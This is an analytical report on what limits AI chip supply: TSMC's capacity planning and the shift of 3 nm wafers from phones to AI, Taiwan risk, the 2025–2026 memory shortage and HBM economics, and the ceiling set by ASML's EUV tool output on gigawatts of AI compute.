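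TSMC's preferences also affect how much of its output goes to AI processors. Patel thinks TSMC would rather make Amazon's general-purpose processors than Amazon's AI chips, because it expects general-purpose processors to grow more steadily. If TSMC is worried about an AI bust, it has good reason to favor products that would still sell afterwards.

### Whether caution weakens demand signals

Some analysts argue that the AI boom has had the opposite problem to the bullwhip effect, with each supplier building somewhat less capacity than its customers ask for. If AI companies want 100 units of extra capacity and each of three successive suppliers plans for 90% of what its customer requests, the last will add capacity for about 73.

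Patel reports that suppliers keep telling his firm its demand forecasts are too high. When a forecast proves right, they say next year's is too high. He attributes this to their memory of past booms and busts. Patel has an interest in saying so, since his firm sells those forecasts, but Wei described TSMC's approach in similar terms. In July, Wei said he believed that every customer told him the truth, but that "all the truth together is not a truth". TSMC therefore makes its own, lower estimate of demand.

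TSMC can discount its customers' combined forecasts without underestimating demand. Patel notes that many planned data centers could use either Nvidia's chips or a rival's. If both suppliers honestly expect to supply the same data center, their forecasts count its demand twice, and TSMC is right to build less than the total.

Customers can also over-order while TSMC is cautious about building capacity. Suppose customers need 100 wafers and order 150. If TSMC discounts the orders by a third, it builds exactly enough capacity. If it discounts them by half, it builds capacity for only 75 wafers, and there is a real shortage despite the inflated orders. Forecasters therefore can't conclude from inflated orders alone that TSMC has built too much, or from a real shortage that the orders were honest.

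The clearest test will come when new fabs open, with most of the new capacity arriving in 2028. If customers had over-ordered, they would cancel orders or let chips pile up once deliveries improved. If TSMC had underestimated demand, the new lines would fill immediately and customers would keep asking for more.

Idle chips would give an earlier warning. TSMC has sent teams to American data centers to check construction and power supply, and in October it reported good findings. This is useful evidence, though TSMC has an interest in reassuring its investors. The checks also can't show whether customers will want the same amount of computing in three years.

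Rising rents for existing chips are better evidence of real current demand than a long order book, because a company can hoard rented chips but has to pay for every hour. Patel reports that some AI developers agreed to rent H100s for two to three years at up to $2.40 an hour, when the chips cost about $1.40 an hour to own and run. He had put a typical rental price in 2024 at about $2 an hour. Chiam and colleagues could not find even a small cluster to rent in March 2026.

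TSMC's repeated upward revisions fit the idea that it had been too cautious but don't prove it, because the chip industry also kept raising its forecasts until mid-2022, just before sales fell. Non-cancelable orders make a sudden collapse less likely this time, but they don't prevent a surplus, which the customer is left with, as Nvidia's losses in 2022 showed.

On balance, the evidence to late 2026 points more to too little capacity than to inflated demand. To measure the two separately, a researcher would need to compare what each customer first requested, what TSMC planned to build, and how many of the resulting chips were running two years later. TSMC and its customers don't publish those records.

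### Wafers that moved from phones to AI

TSMC's 3 nm process began earning revenue in 2023, and almost all the early customers made phones and PCs. AI chips mostly used older 4 and 5 nm processes. In 2026 the main AI chip designers moved to 3 nm at about the same time: Nvidia with Rubin, Google with its latest TPUs and Amazon with Trainium3. The processors and networking chips used alongside them also moved to 3 nm.

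Chiam and colleagues estimate that AI will take just under 60% of 3 nm output in 2026 and 86% in 2027. These shares can't be compared with Epoch AI's 12% for 2025, which covered 3 to 5 nm and only the main processor dies. The 2027 figure is a projection from their firm's models, which can change quickly. In January 2026, Kundojjala and colleagues at the same firm expected Nvidia to overtake Apple in 3 nm wafers by the last quarter of 2027. Two months later, Chiam and colleagues projected that phones and ordinary processors would get only 14% of 3 nm output in 2027.

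Phone makers gave up 3 nm capacity for several reasons. Apple was moving its newest designs to 2 nm. AI chips bring TSMC more revenue because they are larger and need more complex packaging, and AI chip designers expect faster growth. Higher memory prices also made phones more expensive. In early 2026, phone companies had ordered chips expecting sales to grow slightly, but Chiam and colleagues saw signs of a fall of more than 10%.

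TSMC's accounts show a smaller shift. Phones fell from 29% of revenue in 2025 to 21% in the third quarter of 2026, while high-performance computing, which includes AI chips and PC processors, rose from 58% to 68%. But total revenue grew so much that phone revenue still rose, from an average of $8.8 billion a quarter in 2025 to about $9.8 billion in the third quarter of 2026. The third quarter is often strong for phones, and wafer prices had risen, so the number of phone wafers may still have fallen. Wei said in January that TSMC mainly made chips for expensive phones, whose buyers care less about the price of memory.

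Moving 3 nm wafers from phones to AI chips can add a lot of compute. Chiam and colleagues estimate that phone makers will use 437,000 of these wafers in 2026. A quarter of those would be enough for about 700,000 Rubin chips or 1.5 million TPUv7s. The TPUs would equal about 3.5 million H100s, or roughly a sixth of all the AI compute sold by the end of 2025. TSMC would also need more memory and packaging to finish the chips. In March, Chiam and colleagues described packaging as tight but easing, but in July Wei said it was so scarce that it limited customers' growth.

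A transfer like this can happen only once. If $s$ is AI's share of output and $K$ is total output, AI's wafers grow by a factor of

$$\frac{s_2}{s_1} \times \frac{K_2}{K_1}.$$

The share can't exceed 100%, so growth must eventually come from total output. The table assumes that 3 nm output grows 25% a year, the rate an analyst on the July call recalled from a TSMC presentation on 3 and 5 nm capacity. Wei said the figure was now higher. The shares for 2026 and 2027 are the SemiAnalysis estimates, and those for later years are upper limits.

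| Year | AI's share of 3 nm output | Growth in AI's wafers | Compute per wafer needed for 2.5-fold growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2026 | 60% | | |
| 2027 | 86% | 1.8-fold | 1.4-fold |
| 2028 | 100% | 1.5-fold | 1.7-fold |
| 2029 | 100% | 1.25-fold | 2-fold |

The last column shows how much compute per wafer would have to grow each year for new AI compute to keep growing 2.5-fold. Better chip designs have greatly increased compute per wafer, but the required increase gets larger as fewer phone wafers are left to move to AI chips. A trend fitted to 2026 and 2027 would include the growth from this transfer and project it into later years, when the transfer could not be repeated.

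AI companies have other sources of wafers. They can keep making older designs on 5 nm, and from about 2027 they can compete for 2 nm. Kundojjala and colleagues estimate that Apple still has a 48% share of 2 nm, so some more capacity can move from phones to AI. Patel said in early 2026 that phones and PCs had no capacity left to give up. That limit is real, but it will therefore arrive later and more gradually than he suggested.

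### Dependence on Taiwan

In early 2026 TSMC made less than 5% of its leading-edge wafers in Arizona. Its main 3 nm fab is in Tainan, in southern Taiwan, and two of the four new 3 nm fabs will be there too. An earthquake, power failure or conflict could therefore interrupt production for many AI chip designers at once.

Earthquakes struck Taiwan in April 2024 and January 2025, but neither visibly interrupted the growth of AI chip sales. Nvidia's revenue kept rising in mid-2024, and TSMC's grew 36% in 2025. These totals rule out a loss large enough to change the yearly trend, but they are too coarse to show a loss of a few days' output, particularly when prices are rising.

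The SemiAnalysis figures imply that TSMC makes at least 1.1 million 3 nm wafers in 2026, so a longer stoppage of one month would deprive AI companies of about 55,000. That is roughly enough for a gigawatt of Rubin systems, by Patel's estimate, or 5% of the 20 gigawatts he expected American data centers to add that year. An earthquake can also ruin wafers that are partway through production, so a fab can lose more than the output it would have finished during the stoppage. If TSMC made up the lost wafers later, the effect would be a short delay, but fabs that already run at full capacity have little room to catch up.

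A war or blockade could stop production for much longer, and customers would need years to move their designs to Samsung or Intel. Data on AI chip sales since 2022 contain no such event, so the error range around a trend fitted to them leaves this risk out. A forecaster has to add it as a separate scenario with its own probability.

TSMC has raised its planned investment in Arizona to $265 billion and is considering sites in Texas. It expects Arizona to hold about 30% of its capacity at 2 nm and below once the complex there is complete, but it has not said when that will be.

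## The memory shortage that began in 2025

Memory already limited the supply of AI chips in 2025. Over the following year the shortage spread to nearly every product that contains memory, and contract prices for ordinary memory chips rose more than fivefold. AI companies could afford those prices more easily than phone makers, so the shortage cut sales of phones and PCs much more visibly than it cut shipments of AI chips.

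### Why AI needs so much memory

A language model generates one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and for each token the processor has to read the model's parameters from memory. If a model has 70 billion parameters of one byte each, an H100, which reads about 3.35 trillion bytes a second, takes 21 milliseconds to read them all. The arithmetic for each token is about 140 billion operations, which the chip could finish in under 0.1 milliseconds. With a single user, the processor therefore spends more than 99% of its time waiting for memory.

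Serving many users at once is more efficient, because the chip reads the model's parameters once to produce a token for each of them. But it must also store a record of each user's text so far, which grows with the text, so memory capacity limits how many users it can serve at once. Memory speed limits how fast the chip generates text, because it must read the parameters and these records to produce each token.

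AI data centers also buy ordinary DRAM for their general-purpose processors and NAND for storage. On its June 2026 earnings call, Micron said AI agents were increasing demand for both, because agents run programs and store a lot of context. AI companies therefore compete with phone and PC makers for the same chips, as well as for the wafers that could be used to make HBM.

### How HBM reduces the number of bits

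A bit of HBM takes about three times as much wafer capacity as a bit of DDR5, the ordinary DRAM in current PCs and servers, according to Micron's *Fiscal Q1 2026 Earnings Call Prepared Remarks* (2025). Micron expects this ratio to rise with each generation of HBM.

Part of the reason is that the vertical wires through the stack and the much wider connection to the processor take up area on each HBM die. Stacking also wastes good dies. If a producer stacks 12 dies and each has a 98% chance of being attached correctly, only 78% of the stacks work, and a failure can ruin all 12 dies.

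If producers process $W$ wafers, use a share $h$ of them for HBM, and face a trade ratio of $r$, the total number of bits, measured in wafers' worth of ordinary DRAM, is

$$B = W\left(1 - h + \frac{h}{r}\right).$$

The table shows what happens when an industry with 100 wafers makes 2.5 times as much HBM. The starting share of 10% is only an example.

| Case | Wafers for HBM | HBM bits | Ordinary DRAM bits | Total bits |
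|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 10 | 3.3 | 90 | 93.3 |
| 2.5 times as much HBM, ratio of 3 | 25 | 8.3 | 75 | 83.3 |
| 2.5 times as much HBM, ratio rises to 4 | 33 | 8.3 | 67 | 75 |

At a ratio of 3, the total falls by 11% and ordinary DRAM by 17%, even though every fab is running at full capacity. The industry would need 15% more wafers to avoid losing any ordinary DRAM.

### Three cautious producers

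SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron dominate the supply of ordinary DRAM as well as HBM. The Chinese company CXMT was fourth in the second quarter of 2026, with 9.5% of DRAM revenue. That figure is from TrendForce, as reported in *Demand destruction is now measurable* (Hetzscholdt, 2026), a digest of industry news written by the AI model Claude.

*The United States’ Accelerating Memory Chip Crunch*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, finds that the three leading memory makers all acknowledge favoring HBM, and that they and their shareholders benefit from the shortage. The research firm IDC (2026) attributes the shortage mainly to AI demand, but also to "deliberate supply discipline" by producers that put profit ahead of volume.

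Their caution stems from a recent surplus. In early 2023 the industry held 31 weeks of memory inventory, according to TechInsights' *The Chip Insider®*, and producers had responded by cutting output and investment. Inventories were back to normal by 2024. Fabs that companies did not start in 2023 would have opened at about the time demand took off.

### From normal stocks to record prices

DRAM prices on the spot market, where buyers pay for immediate delivery, began rising sharply in May 2025. By December, Micron had agreed with buyers on the price and volume of its entire 2026 supply of HBM. It expected the industry's supply to remain "substantially short of the demand for the foreseeable future".

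The contract price of a common DDR5 chip rose from $8.70 in October 2025 to $48 eleven months later. Both prices come from an earnings call by Team Group, a Taiwanese memory-module maker, as reported in *Memory chip CEO warns 2027 shortage will be so bad* (Herbst, 2026). The table uses Micron's accounts to show how much of the increase reached the producers. Its last row comes from Evertiq's *Memory boom* (2026), and the others come from Micron's reports.

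| Micron's quarter ending | Revenue, in billions of dollars | Gross margin |
|---|---|---|
| May 2025 | 9.3 | 39% |
| November 2025 | 13.6 | 57% |
| February 2026 | 23.9 | 75% |
| May 2026 | 41.5 | 85% |
| September 2026 | 54.2 | 87% |

Micron's cost of goods sold was only about 10% higher in May 2026 than a year earlier, according to Micron (2026), so the company was not making 4.5 times as much memory. TechRadar's *Memory price skyrockets as demand for AI data centers* cites an estimate by the research firm Counterpoint that industry-wide DRAM revenue was 369% higher in the third quarter of 2026 than a year earlier, while shipments were up only about 4%.

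The 4% figure is hard to reconcile with Micron's June forecast that the industry would ship 20 to 25% more bits in 2026. Growth may have slowed sharply, or Counterpoint may measure shipments differently. With either figure, the average price rose roughly fourfold. Estimating output from revenue would therefore greatly overstate its growth, just as it would have overstated the fall in 2023.

New factories will add little supply until well into 2027. Producers are short of cleanrooms, the dust-free halls that hold the tools, and Micron reports that cleanrooms are taking longer to build in every region. Some producers have switched space from NAND to DRAM, which restricts the supply of storage instead.

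| Site | Company | Expected date |
|---|---|---|
| Tongluo, Taiwan (an existing fab it bought) | Micron | Significant shipments in mid-2027 |
| Idaho, first fab | Micron | First wafers in mid-2027 |
| Singapore, HBM packaging | Micron | Significant supply in 2027 |
| Yongin, South Korea, first phase | SK Hynix | From mid-2027 |
| P5, South Korea | Samsung | About 2028 |
| Idaho, second fab | Micron | First wafers in late 2028 |
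| Indiana, HBM packaging | SK Hynix | Volume production in the third quarter of 2029 |
| New York, first fab | Micron | 2030 or later |

The Yongin and P5 dates come from Hetzscholdt's digest, and the Indiana date from The Korea Times' *SK Hynix to start US AI chip output in 2029* (2026). A fab produces its first wafers well before it reaches full output, and packaging plants don't add to wafer supply.

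SK Hynix's spending on capacity has grown much less than its profit. The company plans to invest at least 40 trillion won ($30 billion) in capacity in 2026, up from about 30 trillion in 2025, according to Ganglani (2026), in *The memory shortage will last until 2030, SK Hynix says*. Its operating profit in the third quarter alone was 83.3 trillion won. It also plans to return 100 trillion won to shareholders, though much of that comes from a one-off gain on its stake in Kioxia. A lack of cleanrooms limits how many tools it can install, but a company sure of demand through 2030 would have reason to build more cleanrooms.

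In December 2025, Micron planned about $20 billion in capital spending for fiscal 2026. By September 2026, it expected to spend $25 billion in the first half of fiscal 2027 and more in the second half, with most of the increase going to new buildings, according to Wallstreetcn's report on that month's call.

### Stockpiling

Buyers have strong reasons to over-order memory. Gerry Chen, Team Group's chief executive, says that suppliers deliver less than the company's contracts specify, so it buys the rest on the spot market at 30 to 50% above the contract price. Partial deliveries encourage over-ordering, as in earlier shortages, and so do rising prices, because stored chips gain value. Team Group's gross margin rose from 42.8% to 49.3% in one quarter, which is consistent with a module maker having bought chips before prices rose.

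There is little direct evidence of hoarding. *From AI Data Centres to Your Next Smartphone*, published by the Canadian think tank CIGI, mentions reports of hoarding by street traders and large manufacturers in markets from Shenzhen to Tokyo to California, but does not say how much they held. Micron's own inventories rose only slightly, from $8.4 billion in August 2025 to $8.6 billion in May 2026, so any stockpile was building up at its customers.

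SK Hynix told investors in October 2026 that customers were asking for more than twice as much HBM as it could ship, according to Nexithon Technologies' *SK hynix sold out its memory through 2029* (2026). Double ordering could inflate that ratio. A chip designer that needs 100 stacks and asks SK Hynix and Samsung for 80 each overstates its needs by 60%. Double ordering is harder with HBM than with ordinary DRAM, because a designer has to test and approve each supplier's stacks before using them, and only three companies make most HBM.

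### Deposits and long contracts

Long contracts are better evidence of demand than requests. By June 2026 Micron had signed 16 "strategic customer agreements". They typically run for five years, to the end of 2030, but those with automotive customers generally run for three. Customers must pay for fixed volumes whether or not they take them. The largest agreements also set a maximum price, close to the market price in the second quarter of 2026, and a minimum price that would give Micron a higher margin than it earned at the peak of any earlier boom.

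By September Micron had 26 agreements worth about $150 billion. Customers had backed them with $32 billion, mostly in cash deposits, up from $22 billion in June. Fortune (2026) reported that customers who back out lose their money. Customers had committed to buy more than 75% of Micron's 2027 output. SK Hynix has long-term agreements with 14 customers, covering more than half of its capacity for 2027 and 2028.

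These contracts should reduce double ordering, because a buyer can no longer place the same order with two suppliers for free. They would be weakest in a deep slump, because the deposits come to about 21% of the contracts' value. Suppose a customer has agreed to pay at least $100 for memory whose market price has fallen to $60. It could give up its $21 deposit, buy elsewhere, and still save $19, unless Micron enforced the rest of the contract. The minimum prices are so high by past standards that a fall in prices like that of 2022 and 2023 could easily make breaking the contract worthwhile.

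The contracts also don't correct an error that all the customers share. If every cloud company overestimates 2029 demand for AI, the industry will build too much even if each company signs for exactly what it thinks it needs. 杨 reports in *SK海力士CEO：2027年将迎来史上最严重存储芯片短缺* that SK Hynix signed more long-term contracts partly to protect itself against a future surplus. In a surplus, customers would bear much of the loss, as with TSMC's non-cancelable orders.

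### When the shortage might end

Forecasts of when the shortage will end range from 2028 to the mid-2030s, and the longest come from companies that sell memory. SK Hynix's chief executive, Kwak Noh-Jung, has spoken of a shortage lasting through 2030 or beyond, and the chairman of Adata, a Taiwanese maker of memory modules, has spoken of one lasting a decade. Hwang (2026), in the Counterpoint report *Memory Solutions for Gen AI Part 27*, expects the turning point in 2028. Herbst also cites Willy Shih of Harvard Business School, who warns that new supply has ended every previous memory boom.

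| Forecaster | Forecast | Interest | What would have to be true |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adata's chairman | A decade of shortage | Sells modules; gains when its stock rises in price | Demand outgrows several rounds of new fabs |
| SK Hynix, October 2026 | Shortage through 2030 | Sells memory; raised $26.5 billion from US investors in July | AI demand outgrows supply even after the fabs of 2027 and 2028 open |
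| Micron, September 2026 | 2027 and 2028 tighter than 2026; no end in sight | Sells memory; negotiating long contracts | Customers keep raising their requests |
| Team Group's chief, November 2026 | Balance in the second half of 2028 at the earliest | Sells modules; record profit in the shortage | Fabs open on time and demand growth slows |
| IDC, June 2026 | Imbalance beyond 2027 in key segments, but not indefinitely | Sells market research | Producers keep restraining supply |
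| Hwang, March 2026 | Turning point in 2028 | Sells market research | New fabs raise output on schedule |
| Willy Shih | Boom ends when new fabs reach volume, from late 2027 or 2028 | No obvious financial stake | AI demand resembles that of earlier booms |

These companies gain if customers believe their forecasts, though that doesn't make the forecasts wrong. A customer who expects scarcity until 2030 is more likely to sign a five-year contract at a high minimum price.

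Small differences in growth rates account for most of the disagreement. Suppose that at the end of 2027 buyers want 25% more memory than producers can make, and that new fabs then raise supply by 35% a year. If demand grows 25% a year, supply catches up in late 2030, about when SK Hynix expects. If demand grows 15% a year, supply catches up in the spring of 2029, and there would be a surplus by the end of that year if both rates held. A forecaster would have to know the growth of AI spending to within a few percentage points to choose between these dates.

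"Shortage" can also refer to either high prices or unfilled orders. At $48 a chip, some phone makers stop buying and the remaining buyers get what they order, whereas at $8.70 buyers would want more chips than exist. SK Hynix could therefore be right that prices will stay high until 2030, even if customers stop waiting for deliveries in 2028.

Investors seem to doubt the long forecasts. In late October 2026, SK Hynix's shares were just over 50% below their mid-year peak despite its record profit, and Ganglani attributes the fall to fears that AI spending will slow. *Beyond the Memory Cycle* (Howell, 2026) also raises the risk of future overcapacity. Share prices are a noisy guide, but investors have a reason to be accurate because they lose money if they are wrong in either direction.

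Construction schedules make significant relief from the shortage unlikely before late 2027. They are a much weaker guide to supply after 2028, because producers can still decide to build more capacity. Chip forecasters were most optimistic in mid-2022, just before sales fell, so the agreement among suppliers in 2026 is weak evidence about 2030.

### Effects on AI chips, phones and PCs

The losses are clearest in phones and PCs. According to IDC figures cited by Hetzscholdt, smartphone shipments fell 22% and PC shipments fell 20.1% in the third quarter of 2026. In November 2025, IDC had forecast that phone shipments would fall only 0.9% in 2026. It raised the expected drop to 12.9% in February, 13.9% in May and 16.7% in August.

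Memory makes up a large part of the cost of a cheap phone. If memory accounts for 25% of one product's cost and 5% of another's, a fivefold rise in its price doubles the cost of the first and adds 20% to the second. AI chips also sell at high margins, so their designers can absorb more of the increase or pass it on to cloud companies.

Data centers took a growing share of the supply. Micron expected them to receive more than twice as many bits of DRAM and NAND in 2026 as in 2024. By its growth estimates, total DRAM shipments rose only about 50% over the same period. If data centers had used half of all DRAM in 2024, other buyers would have received no more in 2026 than in 2024.

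AI companies had to outbid other buyers to get this memory. In the quarter that ended in May 2025, Micron's gross margin was 58% in the unit that sells HBM and 24% in the unit that supplies phones and PCs. A year later the margins were 83% and 87%. Ordinary DRAM had become so profitable that producers had less reason to move wafers to HBM, and Micron's HBM prices for 2027 rose sharply.

AI chip shipments kept growing during the shortage. The world's AI compute, measured in 8-bit operations, grew about 2.6-fold in the year before November 2026. Nvidia's data-center revenue reached a record $107.6 billion in its latest quarter, Hetzscholdt reports, while gaming cards were scarce. Epoch AI estimates that, over a longer period, the total memory bandwidth shipped with AI chips has grown 4.0- to 4.5-fold a year. Even so, AI companies might have bought many more chips if memory had been plentiful.

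The shortage may have partly reduced the quality of AI hardware rather than the quantity. Micron reported that customers were putting slightly less DRAM in each server than it had expected, to ship more servers. According to Nexithon Technologies, Nvidia lowered the memory bandwidth of its Rubin chips by 13% so that more suppliers' HBM would qualify. A Rubin chip with slower memory counts as the same number of H100-equivalents, even though it generates text more slowly when memory limits its speed.

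Memory probably kept AI chip output below demand in 2026, but public data isn't enough to calculate by how much, because TSMC's wafers and packaging were scarce too. If there was enough memory for 100 chips and enough wafers for 105, for example, unlimited memory would have added only 5% to output.

The limit could become tighter, because AI's share of memory can't keep rising. In the earlier example, HBM grew 2.5-fold when its share rose from 10 to 25 of every 100 wafers. A second 2.5-fold increase would take about 62 wafers, and a third would take 156. DRAM growth of 20 to 25% a year would close little of that gap. AI companies would then need to get much more computing out of each bit of memory, or their growth would slow to the pace at which producers build fabs.

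## Lithography machines from ASML

TSMC, Samsung, Intel and the big memory makers all buy their EUV tools from ASML, so its output limits how fast they can equip new fabs. In March 2026 Patel predicted that these tools would be the main limit on AI compute by 2028 or 2029, and that ASML would make just over 100 a year by 2030. By October ASML was aiming to pass that number in 2028, but still expected demand to exceed supply.

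### How an EUV tool prints a pattern

The narrowest line that a lithography tool can print has a width of roughly

$$w = k_1\,\frac{\lambda}{\mathrm{NA}}.$$

Here $\lambda$ is the wavelength of the light, the numerical aperture NA measures how wide a cone of light the optics collect, and $k_1$ depends on the chipmaker's process. The best tools of the previous generation, called immersion DUV tools, use deep ultraviolet light with a wavelength of 193 nm and have an NA of 1.35. If $k_1$ is 0.35, they print lines about 50 nm wide. A standard EUV tool uses light with a wavelength of 13.5 nm and has an NA of 0.33, so with the same $k_1$ it prints lines about 14 nm wide. (Process names such as "3 nm" no longer match any length on the chip.) Chipmakers can print finer patterns with DUV tools by splitting one layer over several exposures, known as multi-patterning, but this adds steps and chances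 for error.

Air and glass absorb EUV light, so the tool works in a vacuum and uses mirrors instead of lenses. A laser makes the light by hitting droplets of molten tin, three times each in Patel's description. The first two pulses spread the tin into the right shape, and the third heats it until it gives off EUV light. Mirrors direct the light onto the mask and then onto the wafer. The tool exposes a field of 26 by 33 mm while the mask and the wafer move in opposite directions, then shifts to the next field. These moving parts accelerate at about 9 g, yet each layer must line up with the one below to within about 3 nm.

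An EUV pass is one exposure of a whole wafer. A 3 nm wafer goes through about 70 lithography steps, about 20 of which are EUV passes.

Nikon and Canon, ASML's rivals in older lithography, never brought an EUV tool into volume production. A newcomer would probably need many years to do so, judging by ASML's newest model. These "high-NA" tools have a numerical aperture of 0.55 and print finer lines in one exposure. Christophe Fouquet, ASML's chief executive, says in *Q3 FY2026 · Earnings Call Transcript* (2026) that the company began developing them more than ten years ago. Intel was using them for some commercial processors by July 2026, Samsung plans to start volume production with them in 2028, and TSMC plans to do so around 2030. ASML already knew how to build EUV tools when it started, which a new competitor would have to learn. Patel thinks China may have some EUV tools of its own by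 the end of the decade.

### Why output is slow to raise

An EUV tool has four main parts. Cymer, an ASML subsidiary in San Diego, makes the light source, and a factory in Connecticut makes the stage that moves the mask. The optics and the stage that moves the wafer come from Europe. ASML needs all four to finish a tool, so it can't use an extra light source without an extra set of optics.

The German company Carl Zeiss makes the most important optics. Patel estimates that each tool has about 18 mirrors, so 65 tools a year would need around 1,200. That is too few for ordinary mass production. Each mirror has many extremely thin layers, and a small defect in one layer or in the curvature can make the mirror useless. Patel guesses that fewer than 1,000 people at Zeiss do this work and says new staff would take a long time to train. These figures are rough, since he gave them from memory in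 an interview. He also says that ASML has more than 10,000 suppliers, including its suppliers' suppliers.

ASML assembles and tests each tool in the Netherlands, takes it apart, and sends it to the customer on many planes. Its staff then rebuild and retest it inside the fab. The process takes many months, so ASML needs more installation crews as well as more factory workers.

AI companies could afford to pay far more for EUV tools, so cost is not the main obstacle to making more of them. Patel estimates that the tools needed to make a gigawatt's worth of AI chips each year cost about $1.2 billion, while the data centers and chips for that gigawatt cost about $50 billion. But ASML and Zeiss would bear much of the loss if they hired and built for a boom that ended early, and Patel says neither had tried to expand very quickly.

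### From tools to gigawatts

Patel starts with a gigawatt of data center capacity filled with Nvidia's Rubin chips, which takes about 55,000 wafers at 3 nm, 6,000 at 5 nm and 170,000 of DRAM. At 20 EUV passes each, the 3 nm wafers need 1.1 million passes. Patel puts the total at about 2 million, which leaves 0.9 million for the other wafers. Nearly all of those must be for DRAM, at roughly five passes per wafer.

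He assumes that a tool processes 75 wafers an hour and works 90% of the time. In a year it makes

$$75 \times 0.9 \times 8{,}760 \approx 590{,}000 \text{ passes}.$$

Two million passes therefore take 3.4 tools, which Patel rounds to 3.5. He counts 250 to 300 tools already in use, adds 70 in 2026 and 80 in 2027, and assumes annual output will rise to 100 by 2030. This gives about 700 tools, enough for 200 gigawatts of new AI chips a year if they made nothing else.

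The same calculation works for any set of assumptions. If chipmakers have $N$ tools that each process $h$ wafers an hour for a fraction $u$ of the time, AI gets a share $s$ of the passes, and a gigawatt takes $E$ passes, the annual output in gigawatts is

$$G = \frac{8{,}760 \times N\,h\,u\,s}{E}.$$

Each row below changes one of Patel's assumptions and keeps the others.

| Change | Gigawatts a year in 2030 |
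|---|---|
| None | 200 |
| AI gets 60% of EUV passes | 120 |
| AI gets 30% of EUV passes | 60 |
| Tools average 100 wafers an hour | ~270 |
| DRAM wafers need eight passes each instead of five | ~160 |
| Only tools delivered before 2030 count | ~170 |

**AI's share** of EUV capacity makes the largest difference. The 200 gigawatts assumes that AI gets every tool, which Patel does not expect. He used the figure to show that OpenAI's goal of adding a gigawatt a week by 2030, or 52 a year, would take only about a quarter of the total. But if AI as a whole got 30% of EUV passes, the total for AI would be 60 gigawatts, and OpenAI would need 52 of them.

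The world is unlikely to use 700 tools for AI alone. At $50 billion per gigawatt, 200 gigawatts would cost $10 trillion a year, about 17 times the $600 billion that Patel expected Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft to invest in 2026. Those 200 gigawatts would also require 11 million 3 nm wafers a year, about ten times the 2026 output that the SemiAnalysis figures imply. The 200 gigawatt figure is therefore best treated as an upper limit set by one type of machine.

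**Throughput** is the most puzzling assumption. ASML (2026) rates its current standard tool, the NXE:3800E, at 230 wafers an hour, three times Patel's figure. It plans to start shipping a 260-wafer-an-hour model in 2027 and to reach at least 330 early in the next decade. Patel says he left out such gains for simplicity, but that doesn't explain the present gap. Much of the gap probably arises because ASML specifies speed at a fairly small dose of light, while chipmakers often expose the finest layers for longer. Many tools in use are also older and slower.

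A rough check against 2025 suggests that 75 wafers an hour is about right as an average for all tools. *The Binding Constraint* (Haubert, 2026) summarizes a study by the energy research firm Enverus, which estimates that AI used 20 to 25% of the world's EUV passes that year. With 275 tools averaging 75 wafers an hour and Patel's other figures, that share would have been enough for 16 to 20 gigawatts of AI chips. Companies bought roughly 13 million H100-equivalents in 2025, which draw between 10 and 20 gigawatts with their servers and cooling, depending on the mix of chips. At 230 wafers an hour, the same share would have produced 50 to 60 gigawatts, far more than companies bought. The check is loose because 2025's chips used older processes than Rubin does, and because it depends on Enverus's estimate of AI's share.

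Even if 75 is right for 2025, the average should rise as faster tools arrive and chipmakers upgrade older ones. An upgrade recently raised the NXE:3800E's output from 220 to 230 wafers an hour. ASML's finance chief, Roger Dassen, says many upgrades are mainly software and take little production time. Patel ignores these gains and so probably underestimates what 700 tools could make in 2030.

**The number of passes per gigawatt** could rise or fall. ASML reports that logic and DRAM makers are using more EUV layers in each new process, which raises the number. High-NA tools lower it because one exposure can replace three or four on a standard tool. But ASML sold only three high-NA tools in the first half of 2026, and TSMC does not plan to use them in volume until around 2030, so they should have little effect on this decade's total.

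A gigawatt measures power, and better chip designs can raise the amount of computing per gigawatt. A limit of 60 gigawatts a year therefore allows much more compute in 2030 than it would have in 2025.

### Whether older processes could get around the limit

Fabs can make 7 nm chips without EUV tools by using multi-patterning on DUV machines. Patel's interviewer proposed making AI chips this way if EUV tools ran short. Nvidia's A100, a 7 nm chip from 2020, performs 312 trillion 16-bit operations a second, compared with about 1,000 trillion or somewhat more for a Blackwell chip. Part of that threefold gain comes from better design, which a new 7 nm chip could copy.

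Patel thinks this could happen if compute became valuable enough, but he expects the loss of performance to be much larger than threefold. Large AI models run on many chips at once, and data moves far more slowly between chips than within one. A 7 nm chip has less computing power, so it has to send more data to its neighbors. To show how much such things matter, he says Blackwell is about 20 times as fast as Hopper when running two large Chinese models at 100 tokens a second.

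That example is weaker than it sounds, because Hopper and Blackwell use practically the same manufacturing process. The gap between them comes from chip design, networking and software, and Patel agrees that engineers could bring some of those improvements, though not all, to a 7 nm chip. Older processes could therefore add some AI compute, but their chips would use more power and each task would need more of them. These chips would be most useful for work that needs little communication between chips.

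ASML (2026) reports that chipmakers are adding capacity for AI at 5 and 4 nm as well as 3 nm. This gives chip designers more choice but doesn't avoid the limit on EUV tool supply, because those processes also use EUV tools.

### Why Enverus expects only 25 gigawatts

Enverus projects 25 gigawatts of AI chip production in 2030, with a range of 18 to 35. Patel's upper limit of 200 gigawatts is eight times the 25-gigawatt projection. Enverus expects AI to get about 30% of EUV passes by 2030, and applying that share to Patel's figures lowers the limit to 60 gigawatts.

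The remaining gap could come from how the two estimates count power. Patel counts the power of a whole data center. If Enverus counts only the chips, which draw roughly half of that power, Patel's comparable figure is 30 gigawatts instead of 60. Leaving out tools that arrive during 2030 would lower it to about 26. The two estimates would then agree closely, and nearly all of the apparent disagreement would come from AI's share and the choice of unit.

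If Enverus instead means whole data centers, its base case looks too low. SemiAnalysis's estimates of AI's share of 3 nm output, combined with Patel's ratio of wafers to gigawatts, imply about 12 gigawatts in 2026 and 21 in 2027, not counting chips made at 4 or 5 nm. The industry would then pass 25 gigawatts well before 2030.

Enverus also assumes that AI will grow mainly through new tools, because chipmakers have already committed existing leading-edge capacity to other products. The shift of 3 nm wafers from phones to AI in 2026 counts against this. AI's share of EUV passes could rise well above 30% if AI companies keep outbidding phone and PC makers. At a 60% share, Patel's method gives 120 gigawatts, or about 60 gigawatts counting only the chips.

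### ASML's record as a forecaster

In November 2022, as much of the chip industry slid into surplus, ASML told investors it planned to be able to build 90 EUV tools a year by 2025 or 2026. In 2025 it delivered 44 standard EUV tools, according to Call Sheet Daily's *ASML Q1'26 Conference Call Notes* (2026). A comparison that RTÉ reported implies 48, possibly because it includes high-NA tools. Either way, someone who used the 2022 plan to forecast deliveries would have expected about twice as many tools as arrived. ASML now expects to pass 90 in 2028.

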